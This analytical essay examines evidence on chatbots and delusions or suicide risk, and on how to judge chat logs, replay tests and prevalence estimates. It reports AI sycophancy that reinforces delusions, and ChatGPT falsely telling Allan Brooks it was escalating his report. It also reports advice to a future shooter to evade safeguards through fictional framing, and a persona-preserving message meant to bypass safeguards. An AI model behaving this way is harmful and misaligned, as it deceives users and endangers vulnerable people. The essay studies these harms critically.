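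The preprint also gives inconsistent figures for some headline results. It reports sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another, and the number of users who expressed romantic interest is given as both 19 of 19 and 15. The published summary gives more than 70% and 15. The preprint's text reports that chatbots encouraged violence in 17% of cases, but its chart caption and the published summary both give 33.3%. The 17% is probably a slip, since 16.7% is the rate at which chatbots *discouraged* violence. The published summary still conflicts with the preprint on sycophancy, because it lists restating the user's words as the most common kind, at 36.3% of chatbot messages, while the preprint gives 37.5% for grand significance.

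These problems all come from counting, so someone who quotes a percentage needs kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, while a lawyer who quotes one reply from a log doesn't.

### What the 19 logs leave open

The researchers dropped logs that didn't appear to show delusions. That makes sense for a study of how delusional conversations go, but it means all 19 logs contain delusions because of how the researchers chose them. They don't report how many logs they dropped for this reason. Someone who was harmed in another way, or who sent in a log where the chatbot behaved well, would not be in the data.

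The study also lacks a comparison group, because nobody applied the 28 codes to ordinary users' logs. It therefore isn't clear whether 70% sycophancy is unusual. The category includes telling someone "Great idea" and restating what they have just said, which chatbots also do when helping with a cover letter. The logs might contain far more sycophancy than normal conversations, or about the same amount but with a more vulnerable user. These possibilities call for different remedies, and the study's data can't show which is correct. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn that their codes describe what happened to their participants and can't be used to separate delusional logs from healthy ones.

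Simulated conversations can supply the missing comparison. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) used pairs of written conversations in which the user became more and more distressed, but was delusional in only one of the two. The models detected the distress about equally well in both versions. But some of them, including the small open models OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, intervened far less often when the user was also delusional. Without the matched conversations, a reader couldn't have told whether these models had missed the distress or had detected it without intervening.

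The most quoted correlation in the Moore study is that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. One explanation is that flirting keeps people talking. Another is that people who are already attached to a chatbot both flirt more and stay longer, in which case a less romantic chatbot might make no difference to them. The data support the abstract's statement that such topics could "promote or result from" heavy use, but not the conclusion's stronger claim that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

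The logs provide little evidence of what happened to people afterwards, because the researchers had no diagnoses or medical outcomes. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), the university's own article about the study, describes how spirals "led to ruined relationships and careers". That may well be true, but the evidence comes from reports by participants and journalists, which have the same weaknesses as any other single-case report.

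### Who drives the false beliefs

A log records the order of the messages as well as their content, which allows a further test. Suppose a user's delusions grow over a month of chatting. The chatbot may have strengthened them, or it may just have echoed a person whose illness was getting worse anyway. If it only echoed the user, its messages should not improve a prediction of what the user will write next that already draws on the user's own earlier messages.

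Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Dynamics of Delusion* on logs from 19 users, totalling 390,447 messages. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, again with a language model, then fitted a statistical model with four pathways of influence: chatbot to user, user to chatbot, and each party on itself.

In this model every delusional message gives a push towards more delusional messages, and the push fades with each turn. For the user's next message, the equation is roughly:

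log-odds of a delusional message = *a* + *b*₁ × *z*₁ + *b*₂ × *z*₂

Here *a* sets the user's baseline, *z*₁ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the remaining influence of the user's own. The *b* values measure the strength of each kind of influence. A similar equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Each message's influence is multiplied by *e*^(−λ) every turn, so half of it is gone after 0.69/λ turns. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds.

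| Pathway | Initial strength (*b*) | Half-life in turns | Strength left after three turns | Average influence over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.56 | 1.09 |

The column for three turns is derived from the published estimates. Users influence chatbots strongly, but the effect is almost gone after a few messages. Chatbots' influence on users is weaker but lasts a little longer. On average, the chatbot's influence on itself is the largest. Once it has endorsed a delusion, it tends to keep doing so. An increase of 1.09 triples the odds, which would raise a typical chatbot's chance of a delusional message in the model from about 7% to about 19%.

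Mehta and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages does more to keep a delusion going than sycophancy, which most public discussion blames. If so, training a chatbot to resist the user's first strange idea won't be enough. It also has to be able to change course after going along with one.

To test whether chatbots influence users at all, the researchers refitted the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. The fit was much worse, with a test statistic of 2,988, where anything above about 8 would have been significant at the usual 5% level. With this many messages, even a weak influence would produce a significant result, so the statistic is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The result is still evidence against the simplest version of the echo theory.

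Mehta and colleagues say clearly that their finding doesn't prove that chatbots caused the delusions. They measured something close to what statisticians call Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps to predict another. A hidden third factor can produce the same pattern. For example, someone who hasn't slept for two days may become steadily more delusional from lack of sleep, and the chatbot's messages could track the decline without adding to it.

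Labelling errors could also distort the results. Measured against human judgment, the labels missed about a fifth of the users' delusional messages. The chatbot's reply may still echo a delusion that the label missed. The reply will then help to predict the user's next message even if it had no effect on the user, because it contains information that the label lost. The labelling model was also given the three previous messages each time, so it may have been more likely to label a message delusional when the ones before it were, which would make delusions look more persistent than they were. Mehta and colleagues note that their statistical model treats the labels as free of error.

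Their evidence makes it more plausible that users and chatbots influence each other, and it is stronger than anything a reader could get from skimming the logs. An experiment would provide even better evidence, but they point out that deliberately leading people into long delusional conversations would be unethical.

### Turning a log into an experiment

A researcher can give a language model a saved conversation up to any user message and generate the next reply. The model works from its context, so it will continue as if it had written the earlier replies itself. The researcher can then change one thing, such as the model or the length of the history, and see whether the reply changes. Researchers can't similarly return a patient to an earlier point and try a different drug.

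*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with logs from 18 of the users in the earlier study. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages, looked for stretches with a lot of the behaviour they wanted to test, and had people check the candidates. This gave 589 conversation histories. At each user message in a history, the model under test received everything up to that point and wrote one reply. GPT-5.1, another language model, scored the reply on 16 of the chatbot codes. The researchers then discarded the reply and moved to the next user message in the original log.

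The results for three of the comparisons, as percentages of replies, were:

| Behaviour | Original logs | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2 | 50.3 | 15.6 |
| Sycophancy | 62.2 | 35.5 | about 21 |
| Romantic or other bonding | 67.0 | 36.0 | 11.1 |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7 | 6.7 | under 1 |
| Discouraging harm | 25.0 | 21.8 | 63.2 |

GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, did far better than the original chatbots. But GPT-4o also did much better than the original logs on most of the measures, even though it had written most of the replies in them. Part of the reason is that a language model's replies vary by chance, and the researchers had chosen histories in which the replies had turned out badly. Similarly, if a hundred people roll a die and only those who rolled a six roll again, their average will fall, though the dice are the same.

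Other possible reasons are that the test used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, while many of the users would have had later ones, and that the test left out the hidden instructions and memory that ChatGPT adds. Moore and colleagues can't say how much each of these matters, and conclude that their test may underestimate how often real chatbots behave this way.

Because of this gap, the amount of progress the table shows depends on the baseline. GPT-5.4 reduced delusional content by 70.6 percentage points relative to the original logs, but by 34.7 points relative to GPT-4o under the same test conditions. The second comparison is fairer, and it still shows a large improvement.

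A log shows what a chatbot did on one occasion, so a terrible reply in it could be typical of the model or a rare accident. Researchers can replay the conversation to estimate what the chatbot tends to do in that situation. The single occasion may be what matters in a lawsuit about one person, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict a product needs to know the tendency.

Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 did more bonding with users than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A low score for bad behaviour also doesn't mean that a model is safe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was the least sycophantic of those tested, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the replies where it could have.

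The experiment that came closest to changing only one element varied the length of the conversation, putting more of the original messages before the same kind of test. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Testing a chatbot by typing in one alarming question may therefore miss failures that become more common after several hundred messages.

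### A scripted user and a different result

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, also studied the effect of length, but they wrote their own conversation. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and chatted with GPT-5.0 Instant for 116 turns. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality.

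The team then gave five models the same test prompts with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well and intervened more firmly with more history. These two often took responsibility for earlier mistakes that GPT-5.0 Instant had made.

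A long history made GPT-5.4 less protective in DelusionEval, but made its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, more protective here. This may be because the two tests lengthen the conversation in different ways. Lee gets visibly more ill between turn 50 and turn 116, so the longer version gives the model more evidence that something is wrong. In DelusionEval, the extra messages come from earlier in the conversation and may be ordinary. A model could be good at recognising an obvious crisis and still become less cautious over a long, mostly normal chat. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the difference between the models may also matter.

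*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a later study of the same problem, criticises Nicholls and colleagues for testing only five models, improvising the script and not making the AI itself an object of the delusion. The improvising matters less than it sounds, because all five models received the same finished text. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with a script in which the chatbot claims to be conscious. A bigger weakness is that Nicholls and colleagues used only one invented user. Real logs are better in this respect because they contain the odd turns that people take in conversation, but the 18 users in DelusionEval are also a small group.

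Another practical problem with replays is that they usually go through the API, the connection that software developers use, and not through the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) directly compares the two in an audit of 20-turn conversations. It also reports that the same API connection, tested two months apart, gave completely reversed behaviour. Unannounced model changes can therefore make replays misleading, as they can with imitated conversations.

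### Why a replay doesn't test the effect on the person

In a replay, the user's messages stay the same whatever the new model says. Suppose the original chatbot told a man he had discovered a new branch of physics, and he replied that he was going to quit his job. A newer model, given the same conversation up to the chatbot's reply, tells him his equations contain an error. The next message in the test is still the one about quitting his job, which he wrote in response to the original chatbot's flattery. The test can't show whether he would have checked the equations, argued, or closed the app and tried another chatbot.

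The newer model also starts from a history it might never have produced. It might have questioned the physics on the first day, and the crisis on the thirtieth might then not have happened. Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, which suggests that continuing a conversation full of another model's flattery is a hard test. A model that fails it may be poor at recovering from mistakes that it would be unlikely to make itself. Replays are therefore better for comparing models in a given situation than for predicting how many users of each model will reach it.

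Scoring replies is also limited because a reply counts as better if it doesn't endorse the delusion, which may not be what helps the user. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so a model could score perfectly by correcting every false belief and still drive the user away. Nicholls and colleagues thought their safer models handled this well, because a chatbot that admits its earlier mistakes may seem less like it has turned on the user. That is a reasonable guess about how users would react, but the only person in their experiment was a researcher pretending to be Lee.

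## The view that anecdotes cannot measure risk

Even an accurate and complete log of a terrible conversation doesn't show how many other conversations went the same way. In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) similarly argue that their colleagues in the humanities overestimate how much a single sample can explain. In what they call "n=1 experiments", a critic typically types a prompt into a chatbot, gets an absurd answer and presents it as proof of what the whole system is like, even though the same prompt might get a sensible answer the next time.

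Proponents of this view point out that Alan Turing's 1950 prediction was statistical. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes. Nobody could check that with one conversation. Proponents also mention critics who emphasized the extra fingers that image generators used to draw on human hands. That criticism no longer applied once the companies fixed the problem.

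Offert and Dhaliwal's remark that "even the best anecdote is a sample" applies to harm reports, although they weren't writing about people harmed by chatbots. They don't want scholars to give up close reading, and they think AI's failures go deeper than a handful of examples can show. Suppose a chatbot sends a billion messages a day. If one in a million encourages self-harm, it sends 1,000 such messages a day. If one in a thousand does, it sends a million. Five shocking transcripts in the newspapers are compatible with either rate.

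Calculating the rate of harm to people requires dividing the number harmed by the number exposed, and anecdotes don't include the number exposed.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

Even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mental health, some of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would still become psychotic or die by suicide each year. The expected number of cases is the number of users multiplied by the yearly rate. The table uses rates of 25 first episodes of psychosis and 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year. These are round numbers close to the usual international estimates, but real rates vary severalfold from place to place.

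| If chatbots did nothing | First episodes of psychosis | Suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed yearly rate per 100,000 people | 25 | 9 |
| Expected in a year among 900 million users | 225,000 | 81,000 |
| Expected in a week | about 4,300 | about 1,600 |
| Expected in a year among the 0.15% of users who seem strongly attached to ChatGPT | about 340 | about 120 |

The calculation also assumes, not quite correctly, that the same 900 million people use ChatGPT all year and that they are as likely to fall ill as anyone else. Some people start or stop using it during the year, so the total number of users will be more than 900 million. Psychosis often starts in early adulthood, so a young user base would raise the first figure, while the absence of people too ill to use a chatbot would lower it. These corrections might halve or double the totals, but they would still be far larger than the Human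 Line Project's 414 cases. At the assumed rate, about 600 ChatGPT users would have a first episode of psychosis every day by chance.

The last row of the table is meant to address the objection that most of those 600 people only asked ChatGPT about recipes or homework, whereas the reported cases involve people who talked to it for hours and grew attached to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week, or 1.35 million people, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At ordinary rates of psychosis and suicide, a few hundred of them a year would have an intimate chat log followed by a psychotic episode or suicide. The real number is probably higher, because people who are lonely or already unwell may be more likely to become attached.

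So a pile of a few hundred tragic stories is about what one would expect from a harmless product of this size. It's also about what one would expect from a harmful one. The number of cases that a product causes in a year is

extra cases = *N* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *N* is the number of users, *r*₁ is the rate of illness among them and *r*₀ is what their rate would have been without the product. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of psychosis by 5%, *r*₁ would be 26.25 per 100,000 and *r*₀ would be 25. That makes 11,250 extra cases a year, far more than anyone has collected. Yet no doctor would notice the difference between 225,000 cases and 236,250, which falls far short of Vandenbroucke's "rule of four".

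Sceptics who argue that 414 reports can't show that chatbots are causing an epidemic sometimes forget that, by the same reasoning, "only 414 out of 900 million" can't show that chatbots are safe.

### What coincidence leaves unexplained

A ChatGPT user may become psychotic by coincidence, but coincidence can't explain why the log shows ChatGPT helping to write the delusion. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) went through more than a million words of Allan Brooks's log. ChatGPT had told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation inside OpenAI for review, which Adler describes as a false promise. A heart attack on the night a man takes a sleeping pill may have nothing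 to do with the pill, whereas Brooks's beliefs were plainly connected to ChatGPT's messages.

A sceptic can reasonably reply that if a chatbot tends to agree with people, and 225,000 of its users would become psychotic every year without using it, it will agree with many delusions. Logs like Brooks's would then exist even if the chatbot had never made anyone ill.

A chatbot may also worsen an illness that it didn't start. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a clinical case report, describes such a patient. The clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, cooperation with treatment and decline, but not the primary cause of the psychosis. The coincidence calculation doesn't address this kind of harm, because it counts how many people fall ill, not how long or how badly. Measuring this harm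 would require comparing the course of illness in patients who used chatbots and in similar patients who didn't. The case report ends with a call for long-term studies of whole populations.

### The search of Danish psychiatric records

The closest thing so far to a count with a denominator comes from Denmark. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million people. According to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), the services treated nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025, and staff wrote more than ten million notes about them. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings of "ChatGPT", such as "ChatGBT", which they got by asking ChatGPT.

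The search turned up 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read them and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Eleven of these cases involved worsening delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or questions about self-injury, and five involved people with eating disorders who used a chatbot to fixate on calories. A few patients had worsened mania, and some with obsessive-compulsive disorder used the chatbot compulsively for relief from intrusive thoughts. The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and another 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

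What rate does this give? It depends on which denominator one picks:

- Out of the 1.4 million people whom the services cover, 38 is 0.003%.
- Out of the 54,000 patients whose records the researchers searched, it is 0.07%.
- Out of the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot, it is 30%.

Reiter thinks data from health providers are probably the best way to get a representative picture of chatbot harm, and he describes this study as covering 1.5 million people. But 1.5 million is roughly the size of the population served, most of whom were never psychiatric patients. The 30% figure doesn't measure risk either, because staff have more reason to record a patient's chatbot use when it seems to be causing problems.

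The 0.07% figure counts every patient without a note as unharmed, though it sounds the most reasonable of the three. Staff in these services don't routinely ask about chatbots, so a missing note can mean that the patient never used one, used one without harm, or didn't discuss it with staff. The third must be common. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health, though some of those surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. There are few figures for psychiatric patients. If even a tenth of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would be 5,400 people, of whom the notes identified 126. The search terms would also have missed patients whose notes named only some other chatbot. The study period starts two months before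 ChatGPT came out, so the denominator includes people who couldn't have used it.

In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many more patients have had a bad experience with a chatbot. But some of the 38 might have got worse anyway, and the researchers say they haven't documented a direct causal relationship. The number of patients harmed by chatbots could therefore be much higher than 38 or somewhat lower. The study also found more notes about such cases over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

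Other people's summaries of the study tend to omit this caution. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), another machine-written entry in its incident monitor, says that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health and even suicides.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI has a better denominator for calculating rates than any hospital, because it knows how many people use ChatGPT. In October 2025 it estimated that possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency appear in about 0.01% of messages and among roughly 0.07% of each week's users. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 630,000 people.

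Like OpenAI's 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent, this figure is based on what users write and doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect on them. OpenAI itself makes the coincidence argument, saying that distress is universal in human societies and that a growing user base will therefore include some of it. The 630,000 is also about 150 times the number of first episodes expected in a week. This gap needn't be alarming, because the 630,000 includes people who have been ill for years, people with mania, and people flagged by mistake by the company's detection system.

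OpenAI's 0.07% estimate could include many false positives. The company concedes in a footnote that when a condition affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. An example with invented error rates shows how this could happen. If one user in 10,000 is in such an emergency in a given week, that is 90,000 people. A system that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else would flag 81,000 people correctly and 540,000 wrongly. Together they make up 0.069% of users, which rounds to the figure OpenAI published, but about seven in eight of them aren't in an emergency. OpenAI doesn't give the real error rates with its estimates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether most of the users it counts are in an emergency.

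Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 doesn't give a yearly one, because the same person may be counted in more than one week. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that future measurements may not be comparable with these. A rise from 0.07% to 0.10% next year could mean that more users are ill, that users are more candid, or that the detector is more sensitive.

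OpenAI also published figures on ChatGPT's replies, which are closer to what a critic of anecdotes would want. It estimated that a model update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real use. But it didn't publish the rate itself, so the drop could have been from 30% to 10.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did publish absolute scores for a set of deliberately hard test conversations, in which the new model behaved as desired 92% of the time and its predecessor 27%. It correctly says that error rates on such a test don't represent ordinary traffic.

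### Anthropic's count of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is closer to a survey of conduct. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 for what it calls disempowerment, meaning that a user ends up with false beliefs about reality, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Since a log rarely shows what someone truly values, the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A small Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

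Claude Opus 4.5 rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality. Many of the summaries resemble what the SPIRALS papers describe. In one group of conversations, the chatbot agreed that users were the targets of surveillance and conspiracies, using phrases such as "SMOKING GUN" and "100% certain", and treated technical glitches as proof. In another, it agreed that users were prophets or gods. Most of the conversations with moderate or severe potential escalated. This strengthens the reply to the coincidence argument, because the researchers found these conversations in ordinary traffic rather than in submitted complaints, so the pattern isn't just a product of who contacts a support group.

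Sharma and colleagues also looked for *actualised* distortion, where the user shows signs of having adopted a false belief or acted on it. They found it in 0.048% of conversations, with a margin of error from 0.045% to 0.052%. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. This is the closest any provider has come to publishing a rate of harm, but it still isn't one. It counts conversations rather than people, so one very unwell user could account for dozens. Nobody followed the users up or knew what they had believed beforehand. Sharma and colleagues think the figure is probably too low, because users who come to regret something seldom return to the same chat to say so. It could also be too high if some users already held the beliefs and would have acted on them anyway.

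The margin of error covers only random sampling error, not mistakes by the model that rated the conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except those the human rated severe. The researchers acknowledge that their figures aren't precise estimates.

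The overall rate also depends on which conversations are in the denominator. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and less than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If more programmers signed up for Claude, the overall rate would fall even if no one's risk changed.

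By accident, the main figures from Denmark, OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly identical:

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish records | Patients whom chatbot use may have harmed, as judged by two researchers reading staff notes | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients over almost three years | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, as detected by OpenAI | Users active in one week | 0.07% |
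| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, as rated by a Claude model | 1.5 million Claude conversations | 0.076% |

The three rows measure different things over different periods, and only the Danish row is an attempt to count people who came to harm. They therefore don't independently confirm that chatbots harm about one user in 1,400.

### Who holds the denominators

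Outsiders can't produce figures like the last two on their own, because only the companies have the conversations. The companies also choose which questions to investigate. In early October 2025, an article in Psychiatric Times (2025) accused technology companies of failing to monitor their chatbots' adverse effects carefully or report them openly. OpenAI published its estimates three weeks later. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT a year after that.

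A company can hold data about a harm without having examined them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one of the company's first signs of trouble came in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders got a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman passed the emails on and asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI therefore learned about the problem from anecdotes, even though it had the world's largest set of conversations from which to calculate a rate. Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, which suggests that the company could have found such conversations by searching for them.

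MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an excerpt from the same article, describes a joint study from late 2024, OpenAI's first on users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The study analysed survey answers from over 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. A study of that size can provide some evidence about loneliness, but not about psychosis. At a rate of 25 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, the expected number among 981 people in a month is 0.02, so the researchers would have had to run the study about 50 times to expect one case.

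Clinical trials have the same limitation. Reiter describes one in which 100 patients used a Google medical chatbot before an appointment while doctors watched, ready to intervene. The doctors never had to stop a session. That is reassuring, but zero interventions among 100 patients is statistically compatible with a true intervention rate of up to about 3%.

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, found that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes including whole conversations, and to rate ChatGPT's answers, partly to make it less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and their job is to improve the answers, not to count the users who came to harm. Pulitzer Center describes the group that reads the most disturbing messages as tiny and unable to keep up.

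Human review may shrink further. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt conversations so that even the company can't read them. Fully automated systems would detect safety problems and pass only serious misuse and critical risks to a small team of people. Users have good reasons to want this privacy, since many tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't tell anyone else. But the change would make every published rate depend even more on a detector whose error rates outsiders don't know.

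Governments could force companies to disclose more of the data. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that several US states have subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into users' safety. But even complete access to the company's servers wouldn't yield a rate of harm, because the servers don't record who went to hospital. Hospitals have that information, but they don't record who was using a chatbot or how. Someone would have to combine the two sources, for instance by asking every patient with a first episode of psychosis, and a similar group of people without one, for their account exports. If heavy use were much more common among the patients in the months before they first became ill, that would be evidence that neither 414 stories nor 1.5 million anonymous conversations can supply.

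## Whether a submitted log is authentic and complete

A study that asked patients for their account exports would need them to be genuine and reasonably complete. A genuine log can still lack messages that would change its meaning. The best-known court dispute over a chatbot log, Raine v. OpenAI, concerns missing context, not forgery.

### Invented and edited text

Forging a chat log takes little skill. Account exports usually store messages as plain text, which anyone can change in a text editor. A person can fake a screenshot by opening a real conversation in a web browser and editing the chatbot's reply with the browser's developer tools. For example, deleting the first word of "Don't stop your medication without asking your doctor" reverses the advice, and the screenshot still looks authentic because the rest of the page is unchanged.

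A log's length is weaker evidence of authenticity than it seems. A forger needs to change only one message in a real log, and a language model can write a long fake one in the right style, even though few people would invent by hand the 121,415 messages that one participant gave Moore and colleagues. Some people also have a motive to deceive. Trolls got into the Human Line Project's support group before it began vetting newcomers, and a lawsuit or a newspaper story could tempt someone to embellish a true account.

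It can also be unclear who wrote what in an unaltered log. One participant in the same study asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the chatbot's message into several new conversations. Someone who saw only one of those later conversations would find the message under the user's name and conclude that the user had invented the persona.

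### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and their original *Complaint* (2025) relied on excerpts from his ChatGPT conversations. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers describe how ChatGPT went from helping him with geometry and chemistry in September 2024 to discussing suicide methods by January. They quote ChatGPT telling Adam, five days before he died, that he did not owe his parents his survival, and allege that it then offered to draft his suicide note.

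In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint had used "selective portions of [Adam's] chats that require more context", but it didn't call the quotations false. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. According to Insurance Journal (2025), this meant pointing him to crisis resources and people he trusted. OpenAI also cited messages in which Adam said he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT.

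Both sides' evidence could be accurate. The lawyers allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so 100 referrals equal about a third of the chats on one April day. But most of his chats wouldn't have called for a referral, and the total doesn't show whether the referrals came when he was in most danger. To judge ChatGPT's conduct, a reader would need every message in which Adam expressed suicidal thoughts, in order, with the reply to each, which neither a few terrible replies nor a count of good ones provides.

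An excerpt can prove that ChatGPT wrote something, but proving that it never did requires the whole record from the period in question. For example, the lawyers claim that when Adam first confided his low mood, ChatGPT "never shut the conversation down or redirected him elsewhere". Gaps within a quotation matter too. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. The lawyers describe this reply as urging him to keep his thoughts secret from his family, and their quotation of it has an ellipsis in the middle. Their reading is natural, but readers should check it against the missing words.

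OpenAI also chose which of Adam's messages about his past to quote. It claimed that a "full reading" shows ChatGPT didn't cause the death, which no log can show. But it did give the court the transcripts, under seal. In an update of 17 December 2025, it reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, which should let outsiders compare at least some of the excerpts with the surrounding messages.

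### Rejected answers, deleted chats and second accounts

Most chatbot apps let a user ask for another answer to the same question. If a model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. A screenshot of that answer is genuine, but it doesn't show the other tries. The user might have been testing the chatbot, or might have been unwell and kept asking until it agreed. In the second case, the user may have come to harm, and the rejected answers are part of how that happened.

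ChatGPT's export preserves rejected answers as side branches, so an investigator can count them. A ChatGPT shared link normally shows only one branch, up to the moment of sharing, and leaves out the user's standing instructions. In 2025, Anthropic's export for Claude gave the time of each message but not the model that wrote it, while Google supplied Gemini conversations as an activity list of prompts and replies. Companies can change these formats at any time, so an investigator should record the download date and keep the original file.

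An export also contains only what is still in the account. One participant gave Moore and colleagues just 125 messages, which could be a short history or what was left of a longer one after deletions. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), interviewees looking back on their delusional spirals used phrases such as "Stupid" and "I was just wrong". Such embarrassment could lead people to delete conversations, and the most embarrassing ones may be those that researchers most need. Dates with no messages, or a reply that refers to a chat missing from the file, can be signs of a gap.

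A complete export of one account can still leave out important context if the user had another account. Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another and kept using ChatGPT. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. Anyone who read the later chats without seeing that advice might mistake them for a writer's research.

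People also move between products. Allan Brooks's switch from ChatGPT to Gemini helped him, but someone else's ChatGPT log might look harmless because the worst exchanges took place in another company's app.

### Influences that a transcript may leave out

If a chatbot calls a user "Prophet" in its first reply of a new conversation, the transcript of that conversation alone doesn't show where the title came from. The chatbot may have picked it up from its memory of earlier chats, or the user may have asked for it in the custom instructions, which the app adds to every conversation. If the user asked for it, the chatbot's fault, if any, was in agreeing.

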